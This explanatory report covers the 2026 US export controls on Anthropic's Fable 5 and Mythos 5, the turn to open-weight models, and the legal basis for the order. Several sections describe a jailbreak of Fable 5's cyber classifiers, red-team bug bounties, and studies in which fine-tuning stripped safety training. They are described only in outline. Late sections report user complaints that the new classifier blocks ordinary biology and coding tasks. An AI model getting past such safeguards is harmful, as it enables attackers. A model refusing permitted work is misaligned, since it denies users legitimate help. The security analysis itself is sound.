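# US restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI models in 2026 and the turn to open-weight AI

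## Open-weight models and US policy before June 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to the most capable AI models of two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. The restrictions began on 12 June, and the last of them ended on 9 July. That day the news agency AFP reported that the moves had sparked growing interest in "open-source" models, especially Chinese ones. Hürriyet Daily News ran the story as *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*.

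The order of events is consistent with AFP's claim but does not prove it. AFP also reported that the rising cost of closed AI and a strong Chinese release at about the same time were drawing customers to open models. How much each factor mattered depends partly on what customers gain by switching, which in turn depends on how open and closed models reach their users.

### Weights and open-weight models

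A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts them until the model gives useful answers to requests. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on AI risks. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

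An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download its weights. The press, including AFP, often calls such models open-source, but strictly, an open-source model also comes with its training code and data, and a licence with few conditions. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models without the training code, and its licence restricts what users may do with them. People can use a closed model only through its developer or a cloud company the developer has licensed. Some closed models work only inside an app. Others have an API, an interface through which a customer's own software sends requests. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further on their own examples. The customer does not get the weights in any of these cases.

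By early 2026 Chinese developers had become particularly important suppliers of open weights. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks, and by August 2025 one of Alibaba's Qwen models was the top open-weight model on Chatbot Arena, a widely used ranking. In the US, OpenAI published two open-weight models that same month, its first since 2019, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a paper on graded access to AI, lists NVIDIA and Meta among the companies that favour openness. AFP therefore somewhat overstated the case when it described France's Mistral as largely alone among Western companies in championing open models, although it also reported that Meta had stepped back.

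### Three ways of using a model

For a customer, the difference between open and closed comes down to who holds the controls.

| | Closed model on the developer's service | Open-weight model on another company's servers | Self-hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can cut off access | The developer | The host, though the customer can move to another host | Nobody from a distance; on rented machines, the company that owns them |
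| Who sees the data | The developer | The host | The user |
| Who can change the safeguards | The developer | The host, and the customer if the host allows it | The user |

A developer that runs a model on its own service controls who can use it and how. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that on 12 June the company had switched off its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers at once. Anthropic had already required Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study and block jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model past its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), when an automated check flags an answer as possibly dangerous, a larger model may review the conversation and withhold the answer. Flagged activity can also lead to a review of other conversations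 on the same account.

Renting a closed model from a cloud company does little to secure access to it. According to *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), AWS offered that earlier Anthropic model only to organisations on an initial allow-list. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that when the June restrictions ended, the company still had to re-enable Fable 5 on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds.

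An open-weight model on another company's servers may look the same to the user as a closed one, but its developer cannot cut off access or see the requests. The host can do both, but if it drops the model, the customer can look for another host that runs the same weights. It therefore matters where a Chinese model runs. Someone who uses DeepSeek's models through DeepSeek's own service sends data to DeepSeek and depends on the company to keep the service running, much as with a closed model. Someone who uses the same weights through an American host does neither, though the host must obey orders from US authorities.

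Self-hosting, which means running a downloaded model on one's own or rented computers, removes the host as well. The user must pay for the machines and the staff to run them. The maker of a self-hosted model has no access to the user's data, AFP reported, but some risks remain. Although Haitham Mengad, who co-founded a music start-up, told AFP that there was no risk in Chinese models, the *International AI Safety Report* warns that anyone who builds on downloaded weights inherits any flaws they contain, including weaknesses that attackers can exploit.

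Users who are free to alter a model can also alter its safeguards. *MAIAM* gathers the experiments on this. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat for less than $200 of computing. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a few hostile examples, or even on harmless data, weakened a model's safety behaviour. Zhan and colleagues removed protections from a closed model through its developer's fine-tuning service, so the weakness is not unique to open-weight models. However, it is far cheaper to exploit when the weights are public, and the developer cannot reverse the changes.

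Developers cannot recall released weights or make users install a fix, because complete, working copies are on machines they do not control. GitHub and Hugging Face, where people share code and models, can delete their copies, which stops many casual users. But anyone who has already downloaded the weights can keep running them or post them elsewhere. Customers who fear losing access will see this permanence as an advantage, while governments that fear misuse will see it as the main danger.

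An open-weight release is permanent only for that version, and the developer can keep the next one closed. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told AFP that if models at the level of Mythos count as risky, China will not want them to be open either. A government can also forbid companies under its jurisdiction to use or host a model, even if it cannot delete the copies.

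### Export controls before June 2026

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical information abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the rules for items with both civilian and military uses. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that these rules assume something moves from one country to another. They fit closed models badly, because people abroad can use a closed model while its weights stay on American servers.

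Until June 2026, US controls on AI mainly targeted hardware. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* traces the tightening of chip controls against China to 2018. According to the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, Washington also worked with the Netherlands and Japan from 2022 to keep chip-making equipment from China, and later controls covered remote cloud computing.

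In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models, according to a Senate floor record on congress.wiki (2026). The requirement for weights exempted open models and applied only to closed models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* noted. On 13 May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it was rescinding the rule. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026), BIS never formally rescinded the rule but does not enforce it.

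The exemption matched an earlier government assessment. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another part of the Commerce Department, had concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor open-weight models and respond as they grew more capable.

### From deregulation to the order of 2 June

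The Trump administration came into office opposed to rules for AI developers. On its first day, it rescinded a Biden-era requirement that they submit safety tests to the government, calling it overly burdensome (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). An AI Action Plan in July 2025 called for removing more regulations, and an executive order in December 2025 targeted states' varying AI laws.

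Separately, in February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to loosen contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, the first time it had given an American company that label, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

Anthropic itself imposed the first limit that spring on a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time). On 7 April, it announced Claude Mythos Preview in *Project Glasswing* (2026) and said it had no plans to make the model generally available because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had used it to find thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The company gave access to eleven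 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could fix flaws before others had similar tools.

Anthropic had an interest in presenting its model as formidable, but the AI Security Institute, a British government body, also tested it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether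 it would succeed against a well-defended system.

In late May the White House was ready to respond with an executive order and had invited AI executives to the signing. It cancelled the event after an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The draft order gave the government up to 90 days with a new model, and the version Trump signed on 2 June cut this to 30.

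Much of the signed text, The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns the cyber defence of federal systems and critical infrastructure. Section 3, on frontier models, gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of hacking ability, with a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates a model a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers in that time. Developers that joined could ask whether a model still in development counted as covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that would receive early access.

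Press accounts tended to simplify the 30-day period. Roytburg and Nolan, for instance, wrote of early access before "broader release". Under the order, the period runs until the planned release to "other trusted partners", so the government gets access before those partners do. The order sets no length for the time between release to the partners and release to the public.

People immediately disagreed about how voluntary the arrangement was. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order did almost nothing to protect Americans. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objected from the other side that a developer can decline to hand over a model but cannot decline the label, since the NSA applies it through a secret test (Breaking Defense, 2026). Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. R Street later called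 the restriction on Fable 5 the preclearance regime that the order had disclaimed. This is a fair complaint about policy, but it would go too far as a reading of the law, because section 3(c) limits only what section 3 itself authorises, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing statutory powers, including export control.

The order does not mention open weights, and a voluntary review gives the US government no power over a foreign developer that publishes them. None of the review process was ready in June. The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to finish the framework, and a White House official told reporters that they had done so on time, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

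### Timeline, 2 June to 9 July 2026

Accounts of these weeks differ on dates. AFP places the order against Anthropic in "early June", and The News International's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 goes public Thursday after US standoff* (2026) dates the start of the limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to mid-June. The table uses the dates in the companies' own posts, 12 June for the order and 26 June for the limits. The date of GPT-5.6's public release comes from Stan's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (2026), and the 2 June news about Mythos Preview comes from Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

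| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the executive order. Anthropic extends Mythos Preview to about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries. |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 to a small number of partners. |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models without a licence. Anthropic takes them offline for everyone. |
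| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. OpenAI, at the government's request, opens GPT-5.6 only to a small group of customers. |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. |
| 1 July | Anthropic makes Fable 5 available again worldwide. |
| 7 July | OpenAI announces that GPT-5.6 will go public. |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public. AFP's report on the turn to open models appears. |

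## The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

### One model in two versions

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions that differed only in their safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and came with safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and answers they classify as dangerous. Anthropic lifted the safeguards against hacking for Mythos 5, which went to organisations that already had Mythos Preview, such as the security partners in Project Glasswing. Anthropic charged the same for both versions, $10 for a million input tokens and $50 for a million output tokens, which was under half of what Mythos Preview cost. A token is about three quarters of an English word.

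Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training another model on Fable 5's answers. When they flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, answered it instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said in its launch post that this affected less than 5% of sessions. In the rest, Fable 5 was effectively as capable as Mythos 5.

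The safety of the public release therefore depended heavily on the classifiers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic began selling such a model to the public less than three months after saying, in April, that no existing safeguards were good enough for one. Anthropic justified the change with test results. Outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak. Another tester sent Fable 5 single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, some using 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and the model complied with none of them. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short first round of testing, and Anthropic conceded that it probably could not rule one out. It aimed to make such jailbreaks so slow and costly that it could catch them before anyone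 used them widely.

A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had informed the government about the launch several times beforehand and met no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Anthropic later said it had explicit approval, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). In the same article, administration officials complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order of 2 June. If they meant the order's review process, the complaint is weak, because the process was voluntary and the agencies had until August to create it. Still, The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* suggests that launching before the process existed added to officials' frustration.

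### From Amazon's report to the Commerce Department's letter

In the days after the launch, researchers at Amazon found a way past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Their reason for testing it is unclear. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how it then reached the government. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call that White House officials had scheduled about something else. The officials suggested raising it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the threat to banks. Jassy did so the same day, and added that the hacking abilities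 of all frontier models, including other companies', were a concern. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. The NSA reviewed Amazon's findings, according to Digital Today, and the administration judged the evidence sufficient.

Amazon's warning may have been more persuasive because the company had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and so had a financial reason to keep quiet.

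The government also had older grievances. Herrera and Nolan summarise a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut it off at the government's request. Other press accounts identified it as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. According to the White House, the administration first threatened export controls over this case, a couple of weeks before Amazon's warning. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had revoked access without any such threat. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If these reports are right, the idea of export controls predated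 Amazon's finding, which would mainly explain the timing of the order.

On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. At 1 pm Eastern Time, according to Axios' source at Anthropic, the government phoned and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no details. (The Decoder reports that the written order set the 90-minute deadline, but Herrera and Nolan also place the deadline before the order.) Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued on several calls that the problem was limited, and Bessent replied that Amodei was making the wrong decision. President Trump personally authorised the controls, according to Quartz (2026). The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm, and users had lost access by about 10 pm.

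### Why a rule about foreign nationals cut off everyone

The letter required Anthropic to get an individual licence before it sent either model abroad or gave a foreign person access, inside or outside the United States, according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It did not order the company to switch anything off. The licence rule applied until further notice, and the letter warned of civil and criminal penalties.

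The Harvard Law Review identifies the order as an "is informed" letter, a private notice in which BIS tells one company that it now needs a licence for a named export. The order also covered deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats such a release as an export to that person's country. It is disputed whether answering a prompt over the internet is an export.

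The letter left Americans inside the United States free to use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An online service can block whole countries, and Anthropic already barred use from China, but a French engineer's connection in Seattle looks the same as an American colleague's. Because the order took effect at once and any mistake could lead to a penalty, Anthropic suspended access for everyone.

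Mythos 5 had far fewer users, all at organisations Anthropic knew, but these organisations also employ foreign nationals. So does Anthropic, whose own foreign staff could no longer use or work on the models without a licence. Reddie observes that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose, which is possible, since it showed every customer the effect of the order. But with a few hours' notice, the company had little alternative. With several weeks, it might have been able to verify some American customers, but it could not have restored access for foreign ones.

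The order also shut out the UK's AI Security Institute, which had made more progress towards a general jailbreak than any other tester Anthropic mentioned at launch.

### The dispute over the danger

Anthropic wrote that evening that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, gave the first detailed public explanation the next day in a post on X. Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found a jailbreak, that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused". He said the administration had then imposed the controls "reluctantly". He also argued that because Anthropic had promoted Mythos as a "cyberweapon", it could hardly call a jailbreak that made the weapon usable "not serious" (New Kerala, 2026).

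Some outsiders agreed that Anthropic had brought this on itself. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher whom Kahn quotes in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), wrote that if a company calls its product a munition in every press release, "eventually a government takes you at your word." This is a fair criticism of the marketing, but it does not show that the jailbreak was dangerous, which depends on what it gave an attacker. Most of the argument was about whether Amazon's method unlocked Mythos's special abilities or only ones people could already get from other models.

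#### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

In its 30 June post, Anthropic explained why it treated some jailbreaks as less serious than others. Its classifiers block clearly dangerous requests, ambiguous requests that could come from either an attacker or someone defending a system, and some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this last group a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

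A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the safety margin should have blocked, so the answer is unlikely to do harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous ability. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of such abilities, letting an attacker use the model almost as if it had no safeguards. Anthropic said that Amazon's method was minor and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

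Under this scheme, the existence of a jailbreak reveals little about the danger, and companies should expect many minor ones. Officials seem to have held Fable 5 to a stricter standard. One complained to Axios that Anthropic had released the model knowing a jailbreak could happen, which Anthropic had said publicly at launch. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could get around, which many AI security experts consider impossible with current methods. Anthropic argued that applying such a standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases.

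#### Anthropic's comparison tests

To show that the jailbreak had unlocked nothing special, Anthropic gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models. It ran two comparisons.

The first concerned the software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified. Many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The second concerned the single case in which Fable 5 also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability. All eight models that Anthropic names, including Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration.

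The result for Kimi K2.7 matters most for policy, because anyone in the world can download that model and an order to Anthropic does not affect it.

These tests support Anthropic's case, but Anthropic ran them itself and had a large financial stake in the outcome. It had confidentially filed to go public, and investors had recently valued it at $965 billion. Its account also changed. On 12 June it described a demonstration that had identified "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities", and it did not mention the exploit code until its post of 30 June. At launch, Anthropic had said that its cybersecurity classifiers covered exploitation, so the bypass had got past them on a type of task they were meant to block, even if the particular result was harmless.

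The tests also leave open how much more Fable 5 could have done with the same method on harder targets, since they show only that weaker models could do what it did in Amazon's report. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz proposed an experiment that would settle this. It would use real, still unpatched software in which Mythos found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. One group, not told where the flaw is, would attack the software using Fable 5 and the bypass, while another group would try with the weaker models. If the first group did no better, that would show the jailbreak adds nothing. Neither of Anthropic's posts reports such an experiment.

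Independent experts mostly took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained. Moussouris thinks defenders need a model to do the things Amazon had shown. About 100 security professionals, from companies including Google, Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter calling on the government to lift the controls, according to Kahn's *Fix this code* (2026). They accepted that the Mythos models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but denied that they were uniquely good at it, and noted that security teams already used other models, including open ones, for the same work. Many of the signatories would want to use Fable 5 themselves, but a flood of new cyberattacks would also hit them first.

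#### The suspicion of Chinese access

Another reason for the order was that the White House suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). Albergotti could not establish which group it was, how it had gained access or what the White House based its suspicion on. An Anthropic spokesperson said that officials had not mentioned Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak and the controls.

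This suspicion would explain the form of the order better than the jailbreak does. Export controls exist to keep technology from foreign adversaries, but a jailbreak is just as useful to criminals in the US. The suspicion could also explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose users did not need a jailbreak to use its hacking skills. However, the government has published no evidence for it, and Sacks's explanation concerned only the jailbreak.

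#### What officials said later

In July a House committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, about the order. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had contacted the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", as S&P Global (2026) reported. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. The order had not gone through a review across government departments, and Kessler said this kind of letter did not need one.

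Outsiders cannot check this account, because the government has not published the evaluation. Shortly after the executive order of 2 June, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. An evaluation that began after Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday would also have had little time to be thorough, since the letter arrived on Friday afternoon. Kessler's statement is more plausible if the evaluation had started earlier and was mostly about Mythos in general, which would fit the reports that the NSA already wanted controls.

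The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to cooperate. Sacks said that Amodei would neither fix the flaw nor withdraw the model. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company had first responded that this was "not a real issue". A source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the matter. Both versions may be partly true. Anthropic clearly did not take Fable 5 down when officials first asked, but it could have declined to do so within 90 minutes and still been willing to work on a fix. Several officials spoke about Anthropic's attitude as much as about security. One source said that the order would never have happened if the company had shown more concern and paused access. Critics suspected that the order was also punishment for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which Sacks denied.

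### The settlement

Talks began the next day. Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, represented the government, and Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington over the weekend. By Tuesday 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. Two days later Politico reported that the sides were working on a deal to restore access and to develop a joint way to judge how serious a jailbreak is.

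The first concession came on 26 June and covered only Mythos 5, while Fable 5 stayed under the original rule. In a new letter, Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were now in place for certain trusted partners. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list contained more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, Bove (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, and Lutnick could change it at any time. The government released the version with fewer safeguards first because it knew who would be using it.

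On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day and on the big cloud platforms soon afterwards. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions of the withdrawal. Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026).

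#### The new classifier

The main technical change was a new safety classifier, which Anthropic trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic, it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often than before during ordinary coding and debugging, and passes them to Opus 4.8. Moussouris had written that nobody could meaningfully fix the problem and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. The first claim looks too strong if the 99% figure is right, but the increase in false alarms supports the second.

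The figure covers one technique. It doesn't measure how well the classifier would do against a different method or a variation designed to avoid it.

Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agrees that they are "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's own report is not public. If Anthropic has described it accurately, it is awkward for the government, because its own testers considered the safeguards that prompted the emergency order on 12 June to be very strong already. CAISI is also the body Kessler pointed to when a member of Congress asked who had assessed the risk. CAISI may have reached this view only after the order, or officials may have thought that even very strong safeguards were not enough for this model. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* found it unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded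 officials to lift the controls.

#### Anthropic's four commitments

Anthropic's post sets out four commitments to the government:

- When a new model substantially advances abilities that matter for national security, government testers will get early access to it and to its safeguards before the broad release, with Anthropic staff to help them.
- Anthropic will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share the safeguards it builds in response, and provide its reports on threats before it publishes them.
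- It will set up teams for joint security research and reserve computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

Anthropic had already worked with the government on testing before release for nearly two years, and the executive order of 2 June had invited developers to offer early access. But the consequences of not taking part had changed. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. The commitments are voluntary in form, but the government can restore the controls if a company breaks one.

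Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on four things: how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily people can find it. In June, the two sides disagreed mainly about the first. With a shared scale, they would have known what to test, though the scale alone would not have given them the answer. The draft does not set a score at which a government should step in.

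### How much disruption the order caused

Fable 5 had been public for only three days when it went offline, so few customers can have come to depend on it. It was offline for less than three weeks. Anthropic wrote of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that is the number who could have used it, whether or not they did. Nolan reported that the British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had already been using Fable 5.

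All of Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Opus 4.8, its best general model until 9 June. Customers who lost Fable 5 could stay with Anthropic and go back to the model they had used the week before. For most people, the direct loss was a few weeks' access to a better model.

Security teams outside the United States were worse off. The exemption of 26 June listed only US organisations. After the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to its other partners at home and abroad. These organisations had been using Mythos models to find flaws in their own software and had fewer good substitutes.

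Soon after Fable 5 returned, some users complained that it now blocked basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, whose founder Andrew Ng sits on Amazon's board. The coding complaints fit Anthropic's announcement that the new classifier would send some routine work to a weaker model. Anthropic gave no figure for the additional false alarms, so it is hard to say how much worse the service became. The biology complaints probably have little to do with the order, because Fable 5 had passed most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8 from the first day. Anthropic later loosened those safeguards.

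Subscribers also objected to new limits on how much they could use Fable 5 before paying extra. The order was not the main cause of these limits either. At launch, Anthropic had said it would remove the model from subscription plans on 23 June because it expected more demand than it could serve. After the model returned, Anthropic included it in the plans until 7 July, for up to half of a subscriber's weekly limit, and then extended this to 12 July.

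The direct loss was small, and customers who only needed a replacement for Fable 5 in June already had Opus 4.8. If the order contributed to their later turn to open-weight models, it probably did so mainly by making them worry about the next interruption, which might last longer or affect a model they had come to rely on. Lutnick gave them some reason to worry, since he reserved the right in both letters to tighten the rules again.

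## Whether using a model over the internet is an export

Lutnick can lawfully restore the controls only if the Commerce Department had the power to impose them, and lawyers disagree about whether it did. Fable 5 stayed on the servers that ran it and users received only its answers, so it is unclear whether Anthropic exported anything. Export law also largely exempts material that anyone can download, so it treats open-weight models very differently from closed ones.

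### The theory behind the letter

The Commerce Department relied on the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use something. The letter required a licence for exports and deemed exports of the models, for sending them from one foreign country to another, and for passing them on within a foreign country, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

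For these rules to stop a foreigner from using Fable 5, three things have to be true:

1. The model is something the EAR cover.
2. The department has a power to require a licence for it by private letter.
3. Letting a person use the model counts as exporting or releasing it.

The EAR do cover the weights. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, everything in the United States is subject to the regulations unless an exclusion applies, even if it is not on the Commerce Department's list of sensitive items. It is less clear whether they cover a model as something separate from its weights. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Commerce had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology does include "models", but the word has been there since at least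 1996, so the drafters were not thinking of anything like Fable 5.

For the power to act by letter, Lutnick cited two provisions. Either would be enough if it applied.

### The two powers Lutnick cited

#### Military intelligence

BIS has often used "is informed" letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Those letters usually concern particular buyers who may be helping to develop weapons of mass destruction, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

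The June letter relied on a different power, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence for "specific exports" when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will serve military intelligence in certain countries, or will reach those countries' military intelligence agencies anywhere in the world. The countries are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, plus a further group that includes Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. News Times reported that Lutnick gave no reason for thinking the restrictions were necessary.

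France, Britain and South Korea are not on the list, yet the letter covered their citizens. The government's best explanation is the risk of "diversion", a word the section also uses. An item sold to a harmless buyer in a friendly country can still end up with Chinese military intelligence, and an online account is easier to share than a machine. This argument would be stronger if the government produced evidence for the reported suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

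But this reasoning would let BIS require a licence to provide almost any useful product to any foreigner, which fits badly with a power over "specific exports". Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on this ground, although it accepts that the models' reported hacking capabilities gave BIS some factual basis for concern.

The section also defines a military-intelligence use narrowly, as work such as developing, operating or repairing listed military items in support of a military intelligence agency. Using Fable 5 to break into a foreign ministry's network does not obviously fit that definition. The government could instead rely on the risk that such an agency would obtain the models, whatever it used them for.

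Anthropic could have applied for licences, but BIS reviews applications under this section with a presumption that it will refuse them.

#### Emerging technology

Lutnick also cited 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the 2018 act. According to the text on FindLaw, it allows the Commerce Secretary to impose interim controls on technology, for example by informing a person that an export needs a licence. The June letter fits that example well. However, the power covers only technology that the government has identified under subsection (a). Subsection (a) requires several departments to work together to identify emerging technologies essential to national security, and to give the public a chance to comment.

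Fable 5 had been out for three days, which left no time for public comment on it. The government might rely on a broader finding about AI, but the published accounts of the letter don't mention one.

US sanctions law bars the president from restricting trade in "informational materials", such as books and films. § 4817(b)(4) forbids the Secretary to use § 4817(b) to restrict technology that the sanctions law exempts. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore goes too far when it describes the exemption as a limit that the EAR lack. If Fable 5 or its answers count as informational materials, which no court has decided, Lutnick could not restrict them under § 4817, but he could still use § 744.22.

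### Whether an answer releases technology

Even if the letter was valid, Anthropic needed a licence only for an export or a similar transfer. The relevant meanings of "export" in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* are an actual shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States and a deemed export, which requires a release of technology or source code. Under Part 734, a release happens when a foreign person's inspection of an item "reveals" technology or source code, or when someone passes either on in speech or writing.

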